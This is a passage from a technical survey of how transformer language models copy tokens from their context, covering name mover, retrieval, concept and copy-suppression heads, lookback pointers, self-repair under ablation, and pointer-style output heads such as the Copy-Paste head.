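In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affect the logits did not attend to the names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) analysed the model more fully and found all the parts of the original circuit, with minor differences.

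In a second task, the model saw one worked example, then a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and had to give the colour of the pencil. Most of the heads that copied names also copied colours. Of the 32 most important heads in each circuit, 25 were the same.

The main difference was in how the model selected what to copy. Instead of S-inhibition heads, which guide the mover heads away from the wrong name, it used what Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads. These bring the object in the question and the word "color" to the last position, which guides the mover heads towards the answer. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking random heads in the same layers made no difference.

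Accuracy was only 49.6% because the S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to behave more as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%. This shows that the same copying heads can work with different ways of choosing a token. Merullo and colleagues also found that these heads write in the direction of the copied token's embedding. Because this model ties its input and output embeddings, that suggests the token reaches the output in a form close to its original representation.

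*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports similar circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, while the models were learning the task or just before. The heads that filled each role sometimes changed later in training, but the overall method stayed the same.

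In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads from models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing two to five heads cut the right name's lead by at least 80% in the Pythia models, while removing one was enough in three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, but notes that the two families also differ in training data and in other ways.

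These single heads may not be name movers. In the two larger Qwen models, the head was in the first layer, where a head at the last position forms its query from the word "to" alone, so it can't identify Mary as the answer. Removing the first layer's attention from these models also reduced their accuracy on general facts by more than 90%, so later heads probably depend on that layer for many tasks. Venkatesh measured the damage from removing heads but did not calculate copy scores.

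### Retrieval heads in long documents

Sometimes the text to copy is a whole phrase that appeared tens of thousands of tokens earlier. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that copy such phrases, using a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. In one example, the hidden sentence gave eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

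While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token is from the hidden sentence and the head attends to it more than to anything else in the text. The score is

retrieval score = number of hidden-sentence tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the hidden sentence

Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence placed at different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Across models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Models given extra training for chat or longer texts used largely the same heads for retrieval as before.

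Switching off the top 20 retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B reduced its score on the test to 63.6, compared with 94.7 after switching off 20 random heads. The answers stayed fluent but became wrong or incomplete. For example, the model might suggest going to the beach, or mention the sandwich and leave out the park. When the model made something up, the retrieval heads tended to attend to the very beginning of the text.

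Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on tasks that depend on the context to different degrees. On questions about recent news articles, switching off 100 retrieval heads reduced F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, to 32.3, whereas switching off 100 random heads left it above 55. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, switching off retrieval heads hardly changed accuracy when the model answered directly. Knowledge stored in the weights can apparently reach the output without these heads.

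Removing 100 retrieval heads affected step-by-step maths most, lowering accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, because the model missed details in the question. Removing 100 random heads also lowered accuracy, to 21.3%, so some of that loss came simply from damaging the model.

The retrieval score depends only on attention, so a head that lowers the logit of the token it finds could score just as high. Switching heads off shows that the model relies on them, but doesn't show whether their output goes directly to the logits or helps a later head find the answer.

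The score also combines two kinds of search. To begin the answer, the model has to use the question. Once it has written "eat a", an induction head could find "sandwich" because it followed the same words in the hidden sentence. A head could get a high score by doing only the easier part. (This is an inference from the definition.)

There is some evidence that much long-range retrieval is a form of induction. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of a model and picked out the 40 whose attention best forecast the next token. It reports that all 40 did this by attending to a token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For 16 heads that read distant parts of novels, this rule made a forecast at 20% of positions and was right 47% of the time. A version that applied at only 10% of positions was right 62% of the time.

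Other work broadened the definition of a retrieval head. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that a score based on exact copying can miss heads that find relevant text for a paraphrase or an inference. It selects heads by how strongly they attend from a question to the relevant text. *DySCO* (2026) uses heads selected this way because they work well across subjects. Such a head might not copy anything, so it is less useful for studying what happens to a copied token.

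### A pointer before the token

A long text usually contains many possible answers. After reading "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to track which colour belongs to which object. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models attach a shared vector, called a binding ID, to each object and its property. Later researchers found vectors that encode the order of mention, such as "first" or "second", and called them ordering IDs.

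The position of "cup" can't contain the colour, because "blue" comes later. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that that position can still contain an address, which a later position links to the colour.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how such addresses work in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

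They also wrote a version in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories, took the residual stream at the last position in the second one and inserted it at the same layer in the first. There were three likely outcomes:

- If the stream already held the drink, the model would answer "tea".
- If it held nothing relevant, the model would still answer "coffee".
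- If it held a pointer to the drink that came first, the model would look that up in the original story and answer "beer".

Between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The last position therefore held a pointer first and the drink only later. Further swaps at other positions filled in the earlier steps:

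| Layers | Position | What the stream holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects | Their order of mention |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The order of the matching character and object, and of the drink itself |
| 34–52 | Last position | The order of the drink to look up |
| After 56 | Last position | The drink |

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model places one copy of a reference next to the information and another where the information will be used, and attention matches the two copies.

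Their paper also comes close to stating the transition claim. They assume that a transformer's first layer represents the input and its last layer the output, and ask what the layers in between represent. In this case, part of the answer is a pointer that neither records nor predicts the word "coffee".

The word itself doesn't have to pass through a pointer stage, however. "Coffee" stays at its own position until the model looks it up between layers 52 and 56. The pointer belongs to the address route. A change in what the last position represents, from an order of mention to a drink, is therefore not a change along the path that carries the drink. (Prakash and colleagues do not draw this distinction.)

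### Pointers that identify the answer

Order of mention works less well in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They too inserted the last position's stream from one text into another.

In one example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The inserted stream could lead the model to different answers, depending on what it holds:

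| What the inserted stream specifies | Name of the mechanism | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second pair | Positional | Jam |
| The pair containing Ann | Lexical | Ale |
| Pie, wherever it is | Reflexive | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | None | Tea |

In lists of 20 pairs or larger groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b-it's answers, and many others were near misses from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped make up for this. A formula combining all three mechanisms had a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1 to the model's probabilities, compared with 0.44 for a formula using only an exact position.

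Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain why a model would use the reflexive mechanism to look up pie when it can seemingly already identify it. Each position can attend only to earlier ones. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in the text, so Tim's position can't contain a record of tea for the question to match. An earlier step has to produce a pointer to Tim, which the model then uses to fetch the name.

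Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether the inserted stream contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. They took the stream from a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. Inserting it at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had no match in the original text. Inserting it one layer later did.

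This is unusually clear evidence of a difference in role. The pointer picks out one particular word, so in that sense its content is already the answer, but the model can't output the word from the pointer alone. It can output the word one layer later. The experiment doesn't show whether the pointer turns into the answer or whether a head fetches the word from its original position and adds it, as the lookup account suggests.

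In Gemma-2-2b-it, the information used for lookup accumulates at the last position in layers 16 to 18. Lys and colleagues placed the average shift from input to output representation in the base version of this model at around layer 17. The texts and methods differed, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But it would make sense if, at many positions, the model has to finish computing what to look up before the representation can begin to resemble the output.

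### Copying a word by its meaning

Name movers and lookbacks copy a particular word from the text. Translation also starts with a word from the text, but the model has to produce a different one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues show that models have separate sets of heads for copying tokens and copying meanings. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

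The search for heads that copy whole words used words and names made up of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". For "waxwing", the prompt contained about 30 random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w".

 (Thirty is an illustrative number, not one taken from the paper.)

They then took one head's output at the position just before the second "w" and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt was different. If this made "ax", the token two positions ahead, more likely, the head had probably carried the whole word. For heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

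The two rankings had little overlap. Heads that copied words (concept heads) were mostly in the early to middle layers, while heads that copied tokens (token heads) were more scattered and more common in late layers. Before copying "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". The model has the whole word only once it reaches the last piece, so its early layers can assemble the meaning there.

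The model predicts "ax" from the position of "w", but the concept head wrote its output one position earlier. For that output to affect "ax", a later head has to read it. So at least part of what a concept head writes serves as material for later steps rather than as an immediate prediction. (This is an inference from the design of the test.)

### Removing one route

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words to repeat, translate or otherwise convert, with 1,024 prompts per task. They removed the highest-ranked heads of one type by fixing their outputs at an average value. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

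| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Mostly unaffected |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Mostly unaffected | Fails |
| Copying English words | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |
| Changing to upper case | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |

Copying nonsense requires the token heads because there is no meaning to copy, while translating requires the concept heads because a translation usually shares no tokens with the original. Either set of heads can copy an English word. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b. The separation between the two sets was weaker for single-token words, which suggests that token heads can sometimes help with meaning too.

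Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. In one sentence, it dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because removing that many heads caused paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. They give examples but don't report how often the models paraphrased.

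Wu and colleagues saw a different result when they switched off 100 retrieval heads. Their model's paraphrases lost much of the original meaning, and "Lunthera", an invented place, became "Lunthara". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wu and colleagues removed more heads than the other experiment did, and an invented name is closer to nonsense than to an English word.

### One meaning in several languages

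If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should work in any language. To test this, Feucht and colleagues had Llama-2-7b translate a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept heads into the model as it processed a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to output the Chinese word for "child", because the heads had supplied the meaning and the new prompt had determined the language.

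Other heads, called function vector heads, carry information about the task. Moving the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one switched the model's answer to English without changing its meaning.

A path through concept heads therefore differs from the path that carries Mary's name. A name mover's output already favours one token, and in GPT-2 it can go straight to the unembedding. The concept heads' output fits "child" in several languages, so later parts of the model have to combine it with the target language to select a token. Both the representation and the token change along this path, while the meaning stays the same. The transition claim describes this sort of path most naturally, although the experiments don't show where the meaning becomes a word.

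A model can re-encode a word even when its output is an exact copy. Llama-2-7b could still repeat English words with its token heads removed, presumably by using their meanings. Comparing the input and output tokens can't show which of these routes the model used.

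## Heads that make a seen token less likely

Some heads find a token in the text and make it less likely to come next. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one in GPT-2 Small, the eighth head in the eleventh of its 12 layers. They call it 10.7 because they count from zero. Its main job, which they call copy suppression, takes three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text.
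2. At the position making the prediction, the head attends to the token's earlier occurrence.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the token's logit.

For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers the logit for that token, which makes "war" more likely.

### One sentence in numbers

Suppose the residual stream holds six numbers. The first three record whether the word at a position is "fair", "love" or "war", and the last three are the current logits of those words as the next token. (The numbers are invented.) Components before the eleventh layer have written (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 4) at "and". If the model stopped there, it would give "love" a probability of 73% and "war" 27%.

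The head forms its query from the last three numbers at "and", (0, 5, 4), and each key from the first three numbers at a position. The dot product of the query and key is 5 at "love" and 0 at the other four words, so the softmax gives "love" 97% of the attention. "War" also has a high logit, but the head can't attend to it because it isn't in the text.

The OV circuit then multiplies the word it found by −2 and adds the result to the last three numbers. The logit of "love" falls to about 3.05, and "war", still at 4, now has a probability of 71%.

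The head has preserved the token's identity, since otherwise it couldn't lower the right logit. But it hasn't passed on its input. In a tied model, a copying head can leave a token's vector unchanged, whereas a suppressing head has to reverse it, because the original vector would raise the token's logit. The record that "love" occurred has become a reason not to predict it. (In an untied model, an unchanged vector could have this effect if the token's unembedding vector pointed away from its embedding. All this is inference from the arithmetic.)

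### Comparing a prediction with a word in the text

An induction head compares two tokens that the model has read. Head 10.7 compares a token that the model expects with one that it has read, although these may have different codes. Write h_i for the stream at the current position and x_j for the stream at an earlier one. The attention score before the softmax is

score from i to j = h_iᵀ W_QK x_j

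Now let e(k) be the vector that records having read token k, and w_U(k) its unembedding vector. A QK matrix that compares predictions with past tokens is

W_QK = sum over all tokens k of w_U(k) e(k)ᵀ

If the vectors e(k) have length one and are nearly at right angles to each other, this matrix turns e(love) into roughly w_U(love). The score is then the dot product of h_i and w_U(love), which is the logit "love" would receive if the model stopped at that layer (normalisation aside). The head therefore attends to whichever past token has the highest such logit.

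This is the same sum of links as in a copying matrix. Finding a predicted token takes the same translation from input code to output code as copying it does. An ideal suppressing head would use the translation in its QK circuit to find the token, and again with a minus sign in its OV circuit to lower it. (This derivation is an inference, not one from the paper.)

If the two codes were identical, "love" would appear the same way in the head's query whether it was a prediction or the word just read. GPT-2 Small has tied embeddings, but its first MLP gives each token a new code, which McDougall and colleagues call the token's effective embedding. When they deleted the original embeddings from the stream just after this MLP, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers therefore seem to rely on the new code, so the unembedding code can be used for predictions.

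### Testing the weights

To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues multiplied out

W_U W_QK E

where E holds the effective embeddings. Each row of the result stands for a predicted token and each column for a token in the text. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the largest entry in a token's row was in its own column, so predicting a token draws the head's attention to that token more than to any other.

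Because the model ties its embedding and unembedding weights, the head might have been matching similar vectors. To test this, the researchers replaced the predictions in the query with effective embeddings, as if the head were looking for another copy of the current token, and the match became much weaker. The same replacement strengthened the match for a head that does look for duplicates.

In the head's OV circuit, W_U W_OV E, attending to a token put that token's own logit among the ten that fell most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The result held up fairly well on real web text. When the head gave a token at least 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

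The token that the head suppresses most is often a variant of the one it attends to. In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first, and in 90% of those cases the first was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". As with the copying of " Ralph" as "alph", the path may preserve the word more reliably than the exact token.

### How much of the head this explains

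These matrices describe what the head does with idealised inputs. To see how much of its work on real text was copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else from its direct effect on the logits. They kept only the 5% of past tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

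share explained = 1 − (divergence with only suppression kept / divergence with the head's effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, or 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss. Restricting only the outputs preserved 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only the past tokens preserved 95.2%. Many other late heads also kept more than half of their effect under the output or attention restrictions, so a high score alone isn't enough to identify a suppressing head.

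It is less clear whether the query is a prediction. When McDougall and colleagues let the head use only the part of its query that pointed along each token's unembedding vector, they recovered only 25% of its effect. Adding the vectors of related words and a learned adjustment for every token raised this to 61%. They don't know what the rest of the query represents. It could be a second code for the same prediction, or a separate sign that an earlier head has copied something.

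Adding more of a predicted name's unembedding vector to the query made the head attend more to that name. The head therefore responds to the predicted name's output representation, but not only to that.

This complicates the idea of a single change from input to output. In the eleventh layer, the stream at "and" holds a prediction while the stream at "love" still holds a record of the text, and the head needs both. The prediction isn't purely an output either. The unembedding would read it as a vote for "love", but the head reads it as a search term and uses it to lower the same token's logit. (McDougall and colleagues don't discuss the transition claim, so this too is an inference.)

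### Heads that seemed to oppose the right answer

Before anyone had described copy suppression, researchers had found heads that seemed to make the model's predictions worse. In the task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. Olsson and colleagues had seen anti-induction heads, which attend to the same token as induction heads but make it less likely.

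Copy suppression explains both. Once the name movers predict Mary, head 10.7 attends to her name and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the answer. When an induction head predicts the next token in a repeated random sequence, the suppressing head attends to that token's first occurrence without needing information about what came before it.

McDougall and colleagues scored heads on both tasks in several model families. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest on both. Making a seen token less likely can improve the prediction in the "love" example and worsen it in the "Mary" example. On web text, head 10.7 made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better, but it helped on average.

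A similar misunderstanding arose about heads thought to recall facts. Given "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 usually repeats "Indonesian". Earlier work found that strengthening head 10.7 and another late head produced more true answers, and called them factual recall heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this result. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

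When the first sentence contained the true answer instead, the same change made GPT-2 less accurate, with fewer than 70% of its answers correct. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70%, mostly because it answered "the" or "also". The heads had been suppressing whatever the model was about to copy, whether or not it was true.

### When other heads are removed

Copy suppression also helps explain why removing a copying head can do surprisingly little damage. Suppose copying heads add 5 to Mary's logit and a suppressing head subtracts 40% of that, leaving 3. If we remove heads that contributed 3 of the 5, the suppressing head subtracts 40% of the remaining 2, leaving 1.2. Mary's logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3, even though no new component has started copying her name.

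Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it between whole attention layers. It also found that late MLP layers make the most likely token less likely, so MLP layers can suppress tokens as well as heads can. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B on ordinary text.

It is also why GPT-2 Small still performs so well when its three name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to two suppressing heads. The name movers' output normally directs these heads' attention to Mary. When the researchers replaced that output with output from sentences with unrelated names, the heads attended about equally to Mary and John.

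Backup heads supply more of the compensation in a different way. They attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, so when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves.

Two recent papers disagree about whether such components are idle until needed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe backups as dormant, and found that removing the name movers and eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components oppose the signal all along. They varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how later components responded. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test opposed the signal in proportion to its strength.

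Ahmad and colleagues saw the same pattern in four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. A suppressing head should oppose a signal in this way. But because the experiment didn't involve finding an earlier copy of a predicted token, it supports standing opposition in larger models, not copy suppression specifically.

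### Copying develops first

McDougall and colleagues suggested that suppressing heads might form to correct naive copying by earlier heads, and proposed checking which of the two develops first. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training on the Mary and John task. Early on, all three did worse than chance because they predicted John, the repeated name, more often than Mary. After 2,000 steps, the smallest was right only 31.7% of the time, even though its general predictions were improving.

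At that point, some heads were already copying John's name. The head that later suppressed it most gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of John. A thousand steps later, it gave that mention 85%, and its direct effect on John's logit had gone from almost zero to clearly negative.

Dahiya and Blondin then put this head's weights from the end of training into the early model, changing nothing else, and accuracy rose to 68.7%. The head could already find the name that the early model was wrongly copying and make it less likely. This fits the idea that suppression corrects copying, though it doesn't establish why training produces the heads in this order. The experiment also doesn't show that the head attends to John because the model predicts John.

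### Larger models and other kinds of suppression

The evidence for copy suppression is weaker in larger models. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three heads that most strongly opposed the right name. In the published version of their paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also found suppressing heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each had a much smaller effect than head 10.7. They suggest that models with more heads distribute the suppression among them. Some of the Llama-2 heads suppressed copying in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. On the name task, there was no clear division between heads that supported the right name and heads that opposed it.

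Newer models have heads that suppress particular answers, but not necessarily by this mechanism. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress an answer when a negation makes it wrong. Replacing their outputs with those from the version without the negation undid 21.4% of the shift between the old and new answers, compared with 2.1% for random heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes heads that suppress the right answer when a model learns a task from examples. These heads attend less to the example answers than the heads that promote the right answer do, which would be unexpected if they mainly found and suppressed copied answers.

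*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this cancellation is probably separate from the suppression in head 10.7.

In two small models, heads lower the logits of tokens they have read without first detecting a prediction of those tokens. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), heads in a model of Sudoku-like puzzles lower the logits of digits already present in a row, column or box. The rules forbid repeats, so a digit's presence is enough to rule it out. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a copying head and a suppressing head attend to the same tokens. They are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's prediction.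 Its OV circuit reverses a token's effect, as head 10.7's does, but its QK circuit can use only the input.

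## Models with a separate copying output

In the copying paths described so far, the unembedding turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model can instead predict a position in the input text, such as position 3, and output the token there. This lookup gives the token's identity, so no vector has to carry it from the input to the prediction.

### From pointer networks to mixtures

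This idea is older than the transformer. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) wanted a neural network to solve problems whose answers are lists of items from the input, such as finding which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. A normal output layer has a fixed number of options, but here the number depends on how many points there are.

Vinyals and colleagues worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. Such networks already used attention to blend the states from different positions into one vector. Their pointer network skips the blending and uses the attention weights themselves as the output probabilities. They got the idea from an ordinary attention model, whose attention already pointed at the right answers. When the task was to find the boundary around 50 points, the pointer network got the whole boundary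 right 72.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary attention model.

A pure pointer can't output a word that isn't in the input, so language models need to combine it with an ordinary output. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CopyNet, in which the vocabulary words and the input positions share a single softmax. This lets the model copy a word from the input even if the word isn't in its vocabulary. In one test, the model had to reproduce two random strings of symbols at the right places in a pattern. CopyNet succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a model with attention alone.

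In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) start with a case almost identical to the lighthouse story: a text introduces a person, and two paragraphs later that person's name is clearly the next word. They point out that attention has to encode the name as a vector and then decode it, even though the output is identical to the input. Blending can also go wrong, as in an example they cite where a model that attends equally to "January" and "March" may end up with a vector closest to "February". A pointer could only output one of the two months in the text. Their model gives the pointer one extra option, the sentinel, and passes any probability the sentinel receives to the ordinary output.

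*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes the pointer-generator network, which summarises news articles. The network calculates a separate probability of generating a word rather than copying one, and reuses its attention weights to choose what to copy. This added 1,153 parameters to a model with about 21.5 million. The pointer-generator needed fewer than 230,000 training steps, while the model without copying trained for about 600,000. In one summary, the model without copying printed markers for unknown words where the pointer-generator wrote "muhammadu buhari".

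Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* that pointers are still useful in transformers, because the ordinary output layer sometimes can't produce the required probabilities. Pointers had come to seem redundant because attention heads can already fetch any earlier token.

### The Copy-Paste head

In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026), Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University add a pointer to modern transformers and train them from scratch. About 60% of the tokens in the training text had occurred earlier in the same 4,000-token context, so there was plenty to copy.

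The model has two outputs that read the same final vector, h_t, at the current position t. One is the ordinary unembedding. The other, the Copy-Paste head, compares h_t with the final vector h_j at every position j up to and including t:

α_j = softmax over all j ≤ t of (W_K h_j) · (W_Q h_t) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions of the stream. This works like the QK circuit of an attention head, but no OV circuit follows it. The head just adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token v:

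p_copy(v) = sum of α_j over all positions j where the token is v

The model also has to determine how much to rely on this pointer. For this, the unembedding has one extra row, for a copy token that is never a correct answer. The probability it receives, c, is the copy gate. A second control is the sink, an extra option with its own learned key that competes with the positions in the text. If the sink's share is s, the effective gate is

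λ = c × (1 − s)

and the final prediction mixes the two outputs:

p(v) = (1 − λ) × p_vocab(v) + λ × p_copy(v)

Here p_vocab is the ordinary prediction without the copy token. The weights α_j exclude the sink, so they still add up to one.

Suppose the context is "cat sat cat mat" and the pointer weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. "Cat" occurs twice, so p_copy("cat") is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the copy gate is 0.8 and the sink's share is 0.25, the effective gate is 0.6. Suppose also that the ordinary output gives "cat" a probability of only 0.05. The final probability is then

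0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.50

Nearly all of it comes from the pointer. A word that isn't in the context, such as "dog", gets its probability only from the ordinary output. If that output gives "dog" 0.3, its final probability is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

Compared with an induction head, the pointer keeps the address route and replaces the carried route with a lookup. On the pointer's path, "cat" has no code that could change, because its identity never becomes a vector at the position making the prediction. Its content stays the same too. Its role does change, from a word in the text to a likely next word, but only because the model multiplies it by two numbers, the pointer weight and the gate. (This comparison is an inference from the equations.)

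One of the paper's tests shows that a token can reach the output by this path alone. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler text and asked 24-layer models for it. Each attention head could look back only 256 tokens, so the layers together could relay the number at most about 6,000 tokens. The model with a pointer still found it 99.4% of the time, and almost as reliably at the start of the longest texts as elsewhere. The same model without a pointer found it 14.3% of the time on average.

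### Better copying with fewer induction heads

The models with a pointer had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. All of these models had 1.7 billion parameters and 768 attention heads, and were tested on a probe of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. A head counted as an induction head if it gave, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would copy. The pointer seems to do work that the ordinary models spread over many heads.

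The pointer also copies better than the ordinary output. On a probe of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million for the correct token. A uniform guess over the vocabulary would have done better, with a loss of 10.8. The model did this badly even though the probe was only half as long as its training texts. With a pointer, the full-attention model predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length.

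The gains are smaller on real text, where a model can often guess the next word without copying it. On seven standard benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter models improved by an average of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. The largest gains, 2.5 to 4 points, were on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. That word has often appeared earlier in the passage. With full attention, the pointer model reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster.

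The exact design of the pointer matters little. Godey and Artzi trained versions with 135 million parameters and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The ordinary model scored 16.34. A separate gate like that of See and colleagues lowered this to 15.94, a shared softmax like CopyNet's to 15.88, and the copy token with a sink to 15.85. The three pointers differ by at most about two standard deviations across training runs, but all three are clearly better than no pointer.

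### What the output matrix loses

A transformer's attention heads can already copy, so it isn't obvious why a pointer should help. The paper's explanation draws on the same researchers' earlier work, *Lost in Backpropagation*, in which Godey and Artzi (2026) argue that the unembedding hinders training because most of the error signal can't pass through it.

In training, the error signal starts as one number per token in the vocabulary, for how much that token's logit should rise or fall. To reach the layers below, the signal must pass backwards through the unembedding, which compresses perhaps 50,000 numbers into a few hundred or a few thousand.

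In a simple example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a stream of two numbers. Its unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for "up", (0, −1) for "down", (−1, 0) for "left" and (1, 0) for "right". The model gives each token a probability of 25%, and the correct token is "up". Ideally, the logit of "up" would rise by 0.75 and the other three would each fall by 0.25. No change to the stream can do this, because any change that raises "up" lowers "down" by the same amount. The part of the signal that gets through is +0.5 for "up", −0.5 for "down" and zero for "left" and "right".

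The lost part here is 58% as long as the full signal, and the surviving part is 82% as long. These add up to more than 100% because the two parts are at right angles. Godey and Artzi's main result is that 95% to 99% of the signal's length was lost in five model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. By the same arithmetic, the surviving part was still about 14% to 31% as long as the original, so the loss was large but smaller than the headline figure suggests.

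Godey and Artzi measured the effect on training by building 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in how many dimensions the output matrix could use, from 32 to 4,096. The model with 4,096 dimensions needed 700 million training tokens to reach the loss that the model with 32 reached after about 11 billion.

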